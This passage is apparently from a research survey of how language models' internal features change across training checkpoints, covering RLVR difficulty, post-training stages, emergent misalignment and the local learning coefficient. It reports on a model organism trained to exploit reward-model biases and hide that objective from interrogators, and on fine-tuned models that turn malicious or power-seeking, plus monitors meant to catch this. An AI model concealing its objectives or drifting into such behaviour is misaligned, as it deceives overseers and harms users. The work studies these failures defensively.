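The results also depend on which dictionary is frozen. The researchers trained several types of dictionary on the same activations and compared the directions of the most amplified features. Among the sparse types, the best matches had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. That is above chance but far below the 0.7 that other studies require to count two features as the same. The general pattern of more formatting and less content held for every type, so it is more reliable than the history of any single feature.

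### Easy and hard problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a frozen dictionary with checkpoints that are much closer together. The researchers sorted competition problems by how often Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved them in eight attempts. They classed problems as easy if the model solved them every time, hard if it never did, and medium otherwise. They used GRPO to train one copy of the model on each group and another on the full data. Training on medium problems gave the highest average score over five benchmarks (38.1, compared with 30.9 before training), while easy problems gave 33.6 and hard ones 31.9.

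The dictionary is a temporal sparse autoencoder, which has an extra term in its loss that encourages some features to stay similar from one token to the next. It has 24,576 features and comes from layer 16 of the full-data model at the last step, step 58. The researchers applied it to 29 checkpoints of the full-data run, one every two steps, and to the models trained on each difficulty. They followed a "ReasonScore" for each feature $i$:

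$$\frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\,H_i^{\alpha}-\frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}.$$

Here $\mu_i^{+}$ is the feature's mean strength on words associated with reasoning, and $\mu_i^{-}$ is its mean strength on all other tokens. $H_i$ is between 0 and 1 and higher when the feature responds to many kinds of reasoning words. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much this breadth counts.

Easy, medium and hard problems strengthened different features. Training on a single easy problem at a time strengthened features for short calculations, including one active on equals signs. Medium problems strengthened a feature for verbs such as "substituting" and "simplifying", and another for phrases such as "we find". Training on hard problems weakened all of these and strengthened a feature for connecting words such as "therefore" and another for the word "is". These words are common in long explanations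 whether or not the reasoning is sound.

The scores of 35 features rose strongly after training on the whole group of hard problems but not after training on the easy or medium groups. The equivalent counts were 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Some of the 35 promote words used in proofs, such as "implies" and "assume", and the paper presents them as reasoning that easier problems do not elicit. But it names only five such features and says the other hard-only features are most likely statistical artefacts. Hard problems also moved the model further from its starting point in the example runs the paper shows, which would allow larger chance changes in the scores. Repeating the hard run with a new seed would show which of the 35 features reappear.

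The timing also depended on problem difficulty. Among the features that every kind of training strengthened, average scores rose earliest with easy problems. They rose most slowly and ended lowest with hard problems, as one would expect when the model is rarely right and so rarely receives a useful reward.

In the full-data run, the researchers picked out 13 features whose ReasonScores were near zero over the first few checkpoints and clearly positive by the end. One is active on the phrase that introduces the final answer, and another on "we can write" before a new equation. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning built these features from scratch. That goes further than the evidence, because an active feature also scores near zero if it responds about equally to reasoning words and other tokens, and its score can rise because it becomes more selective. The starting model already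 solved 65% of the problems in MATH-500, so it must have been able to introduce a final answer. The dictionary also came from the final model, which favours features that are prominent at the end.

Still, this run has 25 checkpoints in its first 50 steps, whereas Du and colleagues have checkpoints only at the start and end of that period. The 13 features rose steadily together rather than appearing at one step. This is the most direct evidence that early feature change in reinforcement learning can be gradual, although the model, layer and training settings differed from those of Du and colleagues, and the researchers selected the features because they rose.

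The fastest change in the same paper was in behaviour. The researchers trained the model on one geometry problem for which it sometimes guessed the right number without any working. Its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46 by step 58, with most of the drop in the first 20 steps, and its accuracy on several benchmarks fell afterwards. Du and colleagues saw something similar in a heavily trained run, where answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, but the same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length on new problems. Testing only the training problems might have made this look like a change in the whole model.

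The mix of problem difficulties may determine whether a model improves smoothly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) uses theory and experiments to analyse a task that requires many steps in sequence. When the problems cover a smooth range of difficulty, the model moves from easier ones to slightly harder ones and improves steadily. When there is a large gap, it plateaus and then improves abruptly, much as in grokking. None of the feature-tracking runs here left such a gap on purpose. Training on easy and hard problems without medium ones, and saving a checkpoint every few steps, would be a good way to look for a representational stage in reinforcement learning.

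## Changes at the boundaries between fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

Developers who publish post-training checkpoints often release only one from the end of each training stage. Comparing these checkpoints can still show whether SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning each change the model's internals in a distinct way. The published comparisons suggest that they do, most clearly for SFT. Whether these changes are evidence of representational stages is a separate question.

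### Concealment features in a deceptive model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations, and to hide that it does so. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study it. They trained this one in three steps, each with its own low-rank adapter:

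- mid-training, which is SFT on synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases;
- DPO on pairs whose preferred answers exploit more of the biases;
- adversarial training, which is more DPO, on pairs whose preferred answer hides the objective and whose rejected answer admits it.

An automated interrogator held 100 conversations with the model after each training stage. It got confessions after mid-training and after the first round of DPO, but almost none after adversarial training.

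In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend looked for features that change along with this behaviour. The findings are preliminary because they come from one independent researcher's forum post about one training run. The data are 3,573 prompts, each with a concealing and a confessing answer. Hoffend ran each answer through the model without its prompt, averaged the layer 50 activations over the whole answer, and encoded the average with a frozen dictionary of 65,536 features. In the finished model, 43 features were reliably more active on concealing answers after correction for the number of features tested.

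Hoffend then followed four of the 43 features through the earlier checkpoints. The table gives each feature's mean activation on concealing answers minus its mean on confessing ones. The "original model" column comes from the earlier analysis that found the 43 features.

| Feature | Original model | Mid-training | DPO | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 (praise, then a dodge) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
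| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404 | 0.000 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Features 53054 and 6725 are active on typical ways of deflecting a question. Neither distinguished the two kinds of answer after mid-training or DPO, but both did after adversarial training. Feature 33404 distinguished them most strongly after mid-training, but the difference shrank by a factor of 11 during DPO and then partly recovered. Hoffend suggests that this feature is a crude early signal to hide something, but did no steering to test this. Feature 57634 changed sign during adversarial training, but it is not one of the 43 because it missed the corrected threshold.

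Hoffend concludes that the deflection features emerge only with adversarial training, but feature 53054 already distinguished the answers in the original Llama model, half as strongly as in the finished model. It stopped doing so after mid-training, so adversarial training seems to have restored and strengthened an earlier difference. Feature 6725 is a better example of emergence.

The effects are small. The p-values for the finished model imply gaps of about 0.15 standard deviations for feature 53054, 0.27 for 6725 and 0.13 for 33404. With 3,573 answers of each kind, gaps of that size are very unlikely to be due to chance. The p-values also imply a standard error of about 0.006 for feature 53054. If the spread was similar after mid-training and DPO, the feature's values at those checkpoints are indistinguishable from zero.

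The choice of features also favours late emergence, because all 43 were selected for differing between paired answers in the finished model. The pairs are the same set that Sheshadri and colleagues built for adversarial training. A feature that distinguished the answers only at the DPO checkpoint would have been excluded. Selecting features separately at each checkpoint would remove this bias. The differences also disappeared when the model processed the whole conversation instead of the answer alone, so the features may behave differently in normal use.

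Three checkpoints can place a change within one training stage, but they cannot show how it progressed during that stage. At the batch size of 32 that Sheshadri and colleagues used, one pass over 3,573 pairs takes about 112 updates. The difference for feature 53054 could have jumped within ten updates, risen steadily throughout, or stayed near zero until the end.

Even so, the date is informative. Both rounds of DPO used the same loss and learning rate, so the new data are the most likely cause of the change.

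### Effective rank across the Tülu recipe

A study of overall geometry has checkpoints within the recipe stages as well as at their ends. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, a NeurIPS conference paper, measured how many directions a model's activations make real use of. They ran 15,000 web passages through each checkpoint, took the last layer's activation at the final token of each, and computed how the variance was divided among perpendicular directions. If direction $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the variance, the effective rank is

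$$\text{rank}_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

With four directions, it works out as follows:

| Shares of the variance | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.2 |

All four directions are in use in every row, but in the last row nearly all the variation lies along one of them.

Li and colleagues studied post-training in Tülu 3.1 8B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They reran the published SFT and DPO recipes to obtain intermediate checkpoints. Effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR. The error bars reflect variation across texts but not across training runs, so the direction of these trends is more certain than their size.

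The form of the DPO loss may explain why effective rank rises during DPO. Li and colleagues point out that the loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example. Contrastive losses train a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones, and they tend to increase effective rank in vision models.

For SFT, they suspect that the expansion reflects memorised instructions. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B from successive pretraining checkpoints, once on Anthropic's chat data and once on the AlpacaFarm dataset, and compared the two models on prompts that suit AlpacaFarm. With more pretraining, the starting model's effective rank rose, and the win rate of the model fine-tuned on Anthropic's data fell from 14% to 9%. This is indirect evidence at best, because the experiment varied the amount of pretraining rather than the expansion during SFT.

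The contraction during RLVR coincided with a loss of variety in the model's answers. Li and colleagues tested the model on problems from a mathematics competition and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was right. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems than its DPO starting point with 16 attempts but fewer with 256. Rare successes count for much more with 256 attempts, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once, compared with 15% in 16 attempts.

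In pretraining, by contrast, the effective rank of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models first collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. The loss function did not change at the second reversal, and the loss fell almost steadily throughout. Li and colleagues reproduced the expansion and later contraction in a small linear model with some classes much more common than others and fewer dimensions than classes. The contraction disappeared when they removed either condition. A model's geometry can therefore reverse direction without a change in the training recipe, although in Tülu's post-training the only reversal came when the developers switched from DPO to RLVR.

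### The size of each recipe stage's mark

Chen and colleagues also examined Tülu, using the links between strongly active features in an earlier and a later layer. They measured the Jaccard overlap between two checkpoints' sets of links. Because the sets are the same size, the overlap also determines the share of links that differ.

| Comparison | Overlap | Links that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and SFT | 0.669 | 20% |
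| SFT and DPO | 0.796 | 11% |
| DPO and RLVR with PPO | 0.958 | 2% |
| DPO and RLVR with GRPO | 0.906 | 5% |
| RLVR with PPO and RLVR with GRPO | 0.903 | 5% |

SFT and DPO account for most of the change. The two RLVR models were trained from the same DPO model, and they differ from each other at least as much as either differs from that model. The changes during RLVR could therefore be specific to each run, but one pair of runs is not enough to establish this. The same comparison is not possible for SFT or DPO because only one checkpoint per recipe stage is public.

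The evidence that SFT leaves a mark is stronger in the small Qwen model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned repeatedly. They later extended that experiment to 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were further from the base model than any two were from each other. The probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21. Much of the change was mundane, as links to a single feature for numbers, blank space and markup accounted for 63% of the weight lost from links that SFT removed but reinforcement learning kept.

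Shi and colleagues found many more model-specific features after SFT than after reinforcement learning, which supports the same conclusion. They also saw this difference when they trained one crosscoder on the base, SFT and reinforcement-learning models together, which removes the need to match features.

None of these comparisons measures how abruptly a model changes. A long training stage with a high learning rate can change a model a lot, but gradually.

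### Stable geometry, changing features

A measure of overall geometry can also miss changes in individual features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After 2,000 training examples, its layer-22 activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 to the originals. But when a frozen dictionary encoded both sets of activations, the similarity between their feature strengths was only 0.557.

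A large component common to all activations can produce this gap. Suppose an activation consists of a constant part of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 2 that carries the information about the text. If fine-tuning replaces the second part with one at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+2^2}\approx 0.96,$$

even though the informative part has changed completely. The dictionary can represent the constant part with its bias term, leaving the features to represent the part that changed.

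Effective rank avoids this problem because Li and colleagues subtract the mean activation first. But it does not depend on which directions carry the variance, so it would still be 2.6 if the 70% share in the example above moved to another direction.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) found a similar contrast in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families by applying dictionaries trained on the base models to the chat versions. The unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by only another 2–3% when the chat model replaced the base model. The dictionaries therefore fitted the chat models almost as well as the base models, but on the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, the Jaccard overlap between their active features was only 0.1 to 0.5.

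One study tested whether features that respond to harmful requests contribute to refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It selected the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model and combined their decoder directions to approximate a known "refusal direction". Removing the combined direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the 64 features that responded most specifically in the base model cut it only to about 70%. Just five features were in both sets. Post-training had apparently connected refusal to features that already existed, though comparing only the base and chat models cannot show which stage of post-training did so.

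### Why a break at a boundary is weak evidence

Even a model that changes as smoothly as possible will show a break where its training changes. Take a model with a single weight $\theta$. SFT pulls the weight towards 1 and reinforcement learning pulls it towards 0, each at a speed proportional to the remaining distance:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=a(1-\theta)\ \text{ during SFT},\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=-a\theta\ \text{ during RL}.$$

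If the weight has reached 0.9 at the switch, its rate of change jumps from $+0.1a$ to $-0.9a$. A plot of the weight therefore shows a sharp peak at the boundary, even though the model has no internal stages and only moves toward its current target.

Gradual drift and representational stages both predict a break where the training recipe changes, so finding one does little to show which is right. This applies to Tülu's switch from expansion to contraction and to Hoffend's deflection features.

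Behaviour at these boundaries also depends on the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often a model goes along with what the user says. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. When the researchers trained the SFT model only on pairs chosen by a GPT judge, the rate was lower than when they used only pairs that contrasted a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The increase after DPO is therefore not necessarily a new stage in the model's development.

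Habits learned in one training stage can persist through later stages. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks unintended habits that Tülu 3 models pick up from their SFT data. DPO and RLVR strengthened some of these habits and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict, but generally did not eliminate them.

Developers could learn more from a boundary by smoothing the transition, for example by gradually shifting the weight from the SFT loss to the DPO loss over several hundred updates. If many features still changed suddenly partway through, the change would be hard to attribute to the recipe, which shifted only slowly. Developers could also reverse the order of two stages. If effective rank falls during RLVR wherever RLVR comes in the sequence, the fall is a response to that kind of training rather than a step in a fixed order of development.

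A break within one recipe stage, where the data and loss stay the same, would be stronger evidence, as long as it did not coincide with a change in the learning rate. The studies above offer no clear example. Effective rank moved in one direction within each part of Tülu's recipe, but that does not rule out a jump. In the Gemma experiment, the similarity of the feature strengths fell to 0.740 after the first 400 examples, then to 0.678, 0.637, 0.602 and 0.557 at equal intervals. The decline was fast at first and then fairly steady, with no readings within the first interval.

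*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares both situations with the same kind of measurement. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's activations what the model should be tracking in its prompt. In OLMo 2 7B, the probes' accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 at the SFT checkpoint, then levelled off through DPO and RLVR. The model's recall failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

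The within-stage comparison used an OLMo 3 7B model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on code. Over 2,400 steps, its recall on a demanding version of the task fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the probes' accuracy showed no trend. The researchers caution that failing to detect a trend does not prove the information in the activations stayed constant.

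## The onset of misaligned behaviour during narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a language model learns from training on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

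An emergently misaligned model misbehaves without a trigger, unlike a backdoored one, which makes it convenient for studying how a change begins. Many runs last only 40 to 120 steps, so researchers can save a checkpoint every few steps and ask each one the same harmless questions. The data and loss function stay the same throughout, so a sudden change cannot come from a new training stage.

### Seven directions fixed in advance

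In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) followed four chat models through fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers chose seven traits instead of training a dictionary. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting human correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence.

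They found a direction for each trait before fine-tuning began. They wrote five standing instructions that express the trait and five that contradict it, and combined each with 30 questions. This gave 150 activations on each side, all from the last token of the prompt at one layer. If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the two averages, the direction of trait $t$ is

$$d_t=\frac{\bar h^+-\bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+-\bar h^-\rVert}.$$

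During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every 10 steps and averaged the activations. The drift along trait $t$ at checkpoint $k$ is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)}=\big(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t.$$

They divided the drift by the length of $\bar h^{(0)}$ to make the models comparable. As with a frozen dictionary, any change in these seven numbers must come from the model. But averaging over 115 prompts dilutes a change that affects only a few prompts, and the numbers don't measure movement at right angles to all seven directions.

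Nghiem and colleagues scored behaviour by having each checkpoint answer 72 open-ended questions once. GPT-4o rated the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. After excluding refusals, incoherent text and unrelated code, they counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

If all 72 answers count, a checkpoint needs at least five misaligned ones to cross the threshold. A model with a constant 4% chance of a misaligned answer would produce five or more at about one checkpoint in six. Over 12 checkpoints, it would probably cross the threshold at least once without having changed. The step at which a run becomes dangerous is therefore only approximate.

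### The main axis of drift

Nghiem and colleagues looked for a common pattern in the drift at the end of 48 runs (four models, four datasets and three seeds). The single axis along which the runs varied most explained 78.6% of the variance. Movement along it mostly meant becoming less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking.

Part of this figure reflects overlap between the traits, because some of their directions, such as those for harmlessness and helpfulness, are already similar. When the researchers replaced the real drifts with random ones of the same length, the main axis explained at most 54.5% of the variance in 95% of the trials. The real runs do share a direction, but their figure should be compared with 54.5%, not with the roughly 14% that seven unrelated directions would give.

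A shared axis is not evidence for or against a stage, because all 48 measurements come from the ends of runs. A model that jumped to its final position would give the same result as one that moved there steadily. The curves over training are more informative. With low-rank adapters, drift along the main axis built up over about 60 steps, so roughly six checkpoints fall within the rise. This looks like continuous movement, but the published curves average three seeds, and averaging three jumps at different steps would also produce a slope.

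### An alarm that fires with the behaviour

Nghiem and colleagues then tried to predict each checkpoint's misalignment rate from its seven drift values. For each model, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the four original datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary mathematics, and a mixture with a few harmful requests. They tested it on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations.

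The test covered 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of the dangerous ones (1.8%) and raised a false alarm on five of the other 251 (2.0%). These error rates are low, but two of the three new datasets consist of harmful advice, much like the medical advice used to fit the monitor. When the researchers fitted it without the medical dataset and tested it on that dataset, it missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

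Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. In 16 of these, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the behavioural crossover. It came earlier in four and later in the other four, with an average lead of 0.4 steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test, not as advance warning.

The internal change and the behaviour may begin at different times, even though the monitor gives no lead. The researchers fitted the monitor to predict the current misalignment rate, so a perfect monitor would fire exactly at the crossover. Comparing the first checkpoint where drift exceeds that of harmless runs with the first where misalignment does could show which comes first. The raw drift values would be better for this than the monitor's predictions, because a random forest's output changes in small steps even when its input changes smoothly.

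### The sparse autoencoder baseline

The same test included a monitor based on an SAE. It missed 31.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 19.9% of the safe ones, even with the regression method that gave the fewest misses.

This is a weak test of dictionary features. The SAE had only 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 entries, far fewer than a normal dictionary. It was trained for a few seconds on a small sample of the original model's activations. Nghiem and colleagues also averaged the activations over all 115 prompts before encoding them, so a feature that is strongly active on only a few prompts could disappear. And there were only 156 checkpoints per model for learning how the 256 features relate to misalignment.

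Even this small dictionary captured much of the relevant information. With another regression method, it missed 41.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, but it scored a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint above a randomly chosen safe one 97.5% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the seven traits. Much of the gap between the two in missed checkpoints therefore comes from predicted rates that were too low to pass the 6% threshold.

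### Equal drift, unequal misalignment

Movement along the main axis does not measure progress towards misalignment, because two copies of one model can move equally far along it and behave differently. Two Llama runs had both moved by about 0.49, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. The full monitor could distinguish them because their values on the seven separate traits differed.

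Much of the drift is a general effect of fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues trained some models on stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and others on cautious stories written for the same prompts. The cautious data produced 72% as much drift as the reckless data in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. But across the four models, the misalignment rate was at most 0.5% after cautious training and 7.4% to 26.4% after reckless training. Total drift could therefore rise smoothly even if the part that produces misalignment changes more abruptly. Subtracting the drift of the cautious run from that of the matching reckless run at each checkpoint would help to isolate that part.

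The researchers also repeated the held-out runs with all the weights trainable. Drift along the main axis then levelled off by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start. Behaviour must have changed early too, since 382 of the 468 checkpoints in these runs were dangerous and 36 of the 468 came from before training. A sudden change seems most likely in full fine-tuning, but here the checkpoints are too far apart to reveal one. Saving the weights after each of the first ten updates would add little overhead.

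### Misalignment after the task is learned

In some larger models, misalignment appears late and quickly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. At each checkpoint of the open models, they collected 720 sentence completions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score them from 0 to 10. Averaging these scores can reveal small shifts that a count of badly misaligned answers would miss.

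In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, the gap between the twins stayed near zero until step 8 of about 40, then widened sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93% of the task. A second seed also had its last safe checkpoint at step 8. This increase is the best behavioural candidate so far for a boundary within one recipe stage, because it was steep, it recurred, and the data stayed the same.

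The timing was less regular elsewhere. The last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein define a safe checkpoint as one with no statistically significant gap between the twins, so a small early effect would be missed and the onset would look later than it was. Only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. The measurements cover only behaviour, so they do not show whether many features changed at the same time.

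Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual onset in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which compared training loss with misalignment for several models and datasets. In most cases, misalignment grew logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuation, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment.

That relation would delay misalignment somewhat, but not enough to explain the DeepSeek result. Suppose the loss halves four times, from 1.6 to 0.1. After the third halving, the loss is 0.2 and has completed 93% of its fall, while misalignment has completed 75% of its rise. If skill at the task follows the loss, a model that has learned 93% of the task should already be clearly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues did not test DeepSeek, so the two results may reflect a difference between the models.

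### The search for a turn in the weights

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, note that Edward Turner and colleagues had reported abrupt transitions during this kind of training in 2025. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for such a transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they trained on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. One of their setups used a single rank-1 adapter, whose correction to the weights consists of just two vectors. For each vector $v$, they computed

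$$\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\big).$$

The value is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses, so a sharp peak could mark a turning point. A peak appeared near step 200 in the first phase, but it did not coincide with the onset of misalignment. The later phases had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

Noise can produce a peak in this measure without a turn. If the updates become mostly noise, the movements before and after step $t$ are unrelated, and the cosine rises from −1 to about 0. A run that has nearly finished learning could therefore show a peak. The researchers left out very small movements, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

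Rao and colleagues also saw an abrupt change in behaviour, but it depended on the data. Training on forty examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice then failed to misalign it again. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the realigned model. The study used one model and does not report repeated seeds, so its failure to reproduce the transition in one setting does not prove that no transition exists.

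### Which traits change first

A single misalignment rate can combine several changes that happen at different times. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can behave quite differently, and that deception rose most consistently after fine-tuning.

Park and colleagues measured hallucination (making up facts) and "evil" (seeking to harm or manipulate) separately. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or mathematical data, with a clean, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version of each, and scored a checkpoint every two steps. Each of the six runs had between 210 and 281 checkpoints. GPT-4.1-mini rated answers from 0 to 100 for each trait. The score was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability GPT-4.1-mini gave to each, so it could rise smoothly where a yes-or-no verdict would have changed abruptly.

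In the medical runs with misaligned data, hallucination rose before malicious answers did. *Emergent Misalignment* gives the lead as 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. The slides for the same study show hallucination rising from step 2 and malicious answers from steps 14 to 16, a gap of only six or seven checkpoints. The study does not define the lead, so the order of the two increases is more reliable than the length of the gap between them.

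In the mathematics runs, hallucination scores passed 60 but malicious scores stayed below 1, so hallucination does not inevitably lead to malice. A simpler explanation for why hallucination appears first is that false medical answers directly train a model to make things up, while the model becomes malicious only by generalising from them. This would fit Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models learn the task first and become misaligned later.

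In Park and colleagues' medical runs, the malicious score reached 31 with mild data and 47 with strong data by step 20, only four to six steps after its onset. That is fast for a run of more than 400 steps, and it casts some doubt on their conclusion that misalignment develops gradually. The rise was spread over two or three checkpoints, so it was probably not a single jump. Each condition was run only once, so it is impossible to know whether the timing would recur. The learning rate was also still rising at this point, which could have caused the acceleration.

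### Persona features and earlier internal change

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues provide the clearest sign of an internal change without a visible behavioural one. They applied a frozen dictionary of 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering with it made the original model misaligned, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

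They then fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score on the behavioural test was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

However, each point on these curves is a separate model at the end of its training. The result shows that the feature responds to a smaller amount of bad data than the behavioural score does, but not whether it also rises earlier within a single run. Applying the same dictionary to every checkpoint could answer that question.

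Similar features exist in open models. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) again compared models before and after training. It identified ten such features in Llama 3.1 8B and ten in Qwen2.5-7B, and removing them made misaligned answers less common. In Llama, the ten features also grew stronger after training on good medical advice, though less so, so a rise in such features is not by itself a reliable warning of misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined four more models and found that fine-tuning shifted only 7% to 27% of the features, with a small fraction of them accounting for most of the change.

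Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They found that a question drew more malicious answers the closer it was to the training data in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. If the same holds during training, misalignment might appear first on questions close to the training data and later on distant ones. The overall rate would then rise smoothly even if the answers to each question changed abruptly. Researchers could check this by sampling many answers to each question at every checkpoint and plotting each question separately.

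## The local learning coefficient and the stages it marks in small transformers

The local learning coefficient (LLC) lets researchers track changes across checkpoints without deciding beforehand what to look for, as they must when they track features, trait directions or answers to test questions. It is a single number for each checkpoint that measures how complex a solution the model has found, based on how the loss changes as the weights move slightly. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the LLC to divide the training of two small transformers into stages. Most later work on the subject builds on this paper.

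The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Developmental interpretability applies the theory to how structure forms during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers treat the optimiser's path as if it were an idealised form of Bayesian learning, derive predictions about stages, and test them on networks trained in the ordinary way.

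### Complexity as a rate of shrinking volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC at a local minimum $w^*$, a setting of the weights where no nearby setting has a lower loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

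The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive integer. In simple cases $m=1$ and the logarithm drops out. A larger $\lambda$ means the volume shrinks faster, so the weights have to be set more precisely to keep the loss low.

A model with one weight $w$ and loss $w^2$ has loss below $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This interval has length $V(\epsilon)=2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$ instead, $V(\epsilon)=2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda=1/4$. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 16 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 4 and the second by only a factor of 2.

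Steepness doesn't affect the exponent. A loss of $100w^2$ gives $V(\epsilon)=0.2\,\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is still 1/2. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, their contributions add, so $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ has an LLC of $1/2+1/4+1/4=1$. A model with $d$ weights therefore has an LLC of at most $d/2$, and real networks are well below that because of redundancy.

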